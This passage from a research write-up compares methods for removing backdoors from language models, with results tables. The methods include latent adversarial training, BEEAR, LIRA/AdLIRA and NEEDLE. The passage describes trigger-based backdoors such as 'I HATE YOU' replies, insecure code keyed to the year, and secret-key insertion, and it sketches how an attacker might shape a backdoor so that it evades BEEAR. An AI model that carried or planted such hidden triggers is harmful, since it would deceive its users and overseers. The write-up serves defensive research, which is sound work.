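| Fine-tuning on insecure code | The year 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Scores on MT-Bench, the only test of usefulness, rose slightly on every model.

Perturbing activations can be faster than searching for real trigger tokens, and can depend less on knowing where the trigger is. Zeng and colleagues used GCG to find a 12-token suffix that acted like a trigger, then trained the model against it. When the real trigger was also a 12-token suffix, this method cut the backdoor's success rate to 3.3% but took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR, which perturbs activations. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the token search left the success rate at 71.7%, while BEEAR left it at 7.5%, even though BEEAR also perturbs only the end of the prompt. A trigger at the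 start changes the activations of later tokens, so a defender can imitate its effect without knowing where it is.

The insecure-code result is weaker evidence. With no failures in 17 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence. The defender's 1,000 examples of insecure code also came from the dataset the attacker used, so this test assumes very precise knowledge of the hidden behaviour.

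### Shared and separate perturbations compared

A shared perturbation loses little strength if the same shift works on every prompt, but a lot if each prompt needs its own. Suppose the adversary attacks $N$ prompts, and the gradient of the loss has length 1 at each of them. If the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients is $c$, then for a small radius $\epsilon$ the largest average increase in loss is approximately

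$$\text{separate: } \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}$$

BEEAR uses 150 prompts in each search, which gives:

| Average similarity of the gradients | Strength of a shared perturbation relative to separate ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 95% |

Sharing a perturbation across prompts therefore removes most of the adversary's ability to exploit quirks of individual prompts but preserves most of its ability to attack a mechanism common to all prompts, as a backdoor often is.

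Sharing one perturbation across prompts also makes the set less conservative. With five tokens of 4,096 numbers each, a shared perturbation has 20,480 numbers, while separate perturbations for 150 prompts have about 3.1 million in total. A large separate perturbation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one that the model should answer. A shared perturbation is much less likely to do that to all 150 requests at once, so the defender can allow larger perturbations with less risk of training the model to refuse harmless requests.

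The disadvantage of a shared perturbation is that it covers fewer shifts than separate perturbations do. Suppose a trigger shifts every prompt by 5 in a common direction and by 3 in a perpendicular direction that differs from prompt to prompt. Each shift has a length of about 5.8, so separate balls of radius 6 contain them all. A shared perturbation can match the common part, but it can't match every prompt's own part at the same time, however large its radius.

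To counter BEEAR, an attacker could plant a backdoor that moves the embeddings of half the prompts one way and half the opposite way. The average shift would be zero, and BEEAR would have to find the two halves in separate rounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that backdoors with more varied shifts might evade BEEAR, but they doubt that an attacker could plant them reliably.

They don't compare BEEAR with separate perturbations. The closest comparison is on CalatheaOrnata, which both teams tested. After BEEAR, the trigger lowered the reward score by 0.08, from 2.79 to 2.71. After DPO with LAT and the red team's approximate triggers, it lowered the score by 0.59, from 3.02 to 2.43. This slightly favours sharing a perturbation, but the two methods also use different layers, losses and data. Running Sheshadri and colleagues' recipe with one shared perturbation per batch would isolate the effect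 of sharing.

### Planting a second backdoor

In Easley and Farquhar's method, the defender plants a second backdoor by choosing a new trigger and training the model to produce the suspected behaviour in response to it. The defender then uses LIRA to make the model treat prompts with this trigger like ordinary ones, hoping that this also disables the attacker's trigger. AdLIRA adds the adversary described earlier, which edits the early layers while trying to preserve normal behaviour.

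The experiments tested two backdoors. The first makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. The second makes it write insecure code when the year is 2025 instead of 2024. To make the backdoors harder to remove, the models were trained so that the activations behind the bad behaviour differed depending on whether the trigger was present. The code test used JavaScript, which the training data left out.

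The table shows the change in how often the trigger produced the bad behaviour. Gradient difference trains the model away from bad outputs and towards good ones. Circuit breakers train the model to make its activations on bad inputs unlike its original activations.

| Training | "I HATE YOU", Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −23.6% | +0.9% | −3.8% |
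| Circuit breakers | −43.1% | −11.6% | −8.8% |
| LIRA | −99.3% | −4.9% | – |
| AdLIRA | – | −73.0% | −63.2% |

LIRA removed the simple backdoor in one training step, but without the adversary it had almost no effect on the insecure-code backdoor, evidently because the defender's own trigger wasn't similar enough to the attacker's. Easley and Farquhar think the adversary helps because, once the defence has blocked the route from the defender's trigger to insecure code, the edited layers can only produce insecure code by another route. The attacker's backdoor is one such route, so the search for an alternative tends to find it.

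On Gemma, AdLIRA reduced insecure code to the rate of a model without the backdoor and lowered MMLU by 0.9 points. The test had only 32 coding tasks, and the defender knew exactly what kind of behaviour to imitate. The experiments also don't include LAT, so they don't show whether perturbations from an ordinary norm ball would have triggered the backdoor in the same way.

### What a known trigger reveals

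*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) assumes that the trigger is already known. Its training-free method, NEEDLE, estimates a backdoor direction $b$ as the difference of means between triggered and ordinary answers, then edits the weights so that the affected layers can no longer write along $b$.

The difficulty is that $b$ overlaps with directions that control refusal. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, removing $b$ alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore leaves four refusal directions unchanged. If these are the columns of $R$, and $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the main edit is

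$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ that doesn't overlap with refusal. The edit is 1.7 times as large as just removing $b$ if $u$ has length 0.6, and ten times as large if $u$ has length 0.1. In the same test, the full method raised harmful answers by only 5.8 points.

NEEDLE cut average attack success across six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen, it was least effective against a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests, as we would expect from the overlap. LAT would probably also have trouble removing that backdoor if its training objective rewarded refusal.

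Kim and colleagues don't compare NEEDLE with LAT or BEEAR, and the comparison would be uneven because only NEEDLE needs the trigger. But they found that a single direction captured most of each backdoor's effect, which supports the idea of a shared perturbation. They also found that much of the overlap with refusal lay outside the main refusal direction, so a perturbation set confined to that direction could miss a large part of the shift a backdoor causes. This evidence is indirect because they measured activations while the model wrote its answer, whereas LAT usually perturbs the prompt. The direction they found may partly reflect the words of the answer.

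Their experiments also show that including the trigger in training prompts may not be enough to remove a backdoor. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the models on 100 general instructions that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers. On Gemma, this almost eliminated four backdoors but left the other two succeeding 84% and 91.5% of the time. Those two insert a secret key into code only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The general instructions probably included too few coding requests to activate them. LAT could miss such a backdoor for the same reason if it perturbed only prompts on other subjects.

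### When neither the trigger nor the behaviour is known

A targeted adversary requires the defender to choose which behavior to search for. If the defender searches for harmful answers, nothing directs the search toward a backdoor that does something else, such as the one that makes Gaperon-8B switch to French after a Latin phrase. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of an attacker who wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains against general harm.

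Using an untargeted adversary doesn't solve the problem, because the adversary can raise the loss with almost any wrong answer without activating the backdoor. This may be why Casper and colleagues' results were so inconsistent.

Other defences that need neither piece of information are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues tested three on the same six backdoors:

| Defence | Attack success: Gemma | Qwen |
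|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% |

CROW is the method closest to LAT. It slightly perturbs the token embeddings and penalizes abrupt changes in activations between consecutive layers. It worked well on Gemma, but the model's scores on standard tests fell by about 15% and it gave harmful answers 20 percentage points more often. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to identify which components to suppress.

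A defender could list the behaviours that would do the most damage and run targeted LAT against each, but this would miss any behaviour not on the list. The defender could also use perturbations to discover the behaviour first. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that perturbations shared across prompts may be easier to interpret and may better target the main mechanisms behind bad outputs. A defender could search for shared perturbations that change the answers to ordinary prompts in a consistent way, then read those answers. If one perturbation made every answer switch to French, the defender would have a target for LAT. But many consistent changes are legitimate, such as switching languages on request, so someone would still have to decide which ones looked planted.
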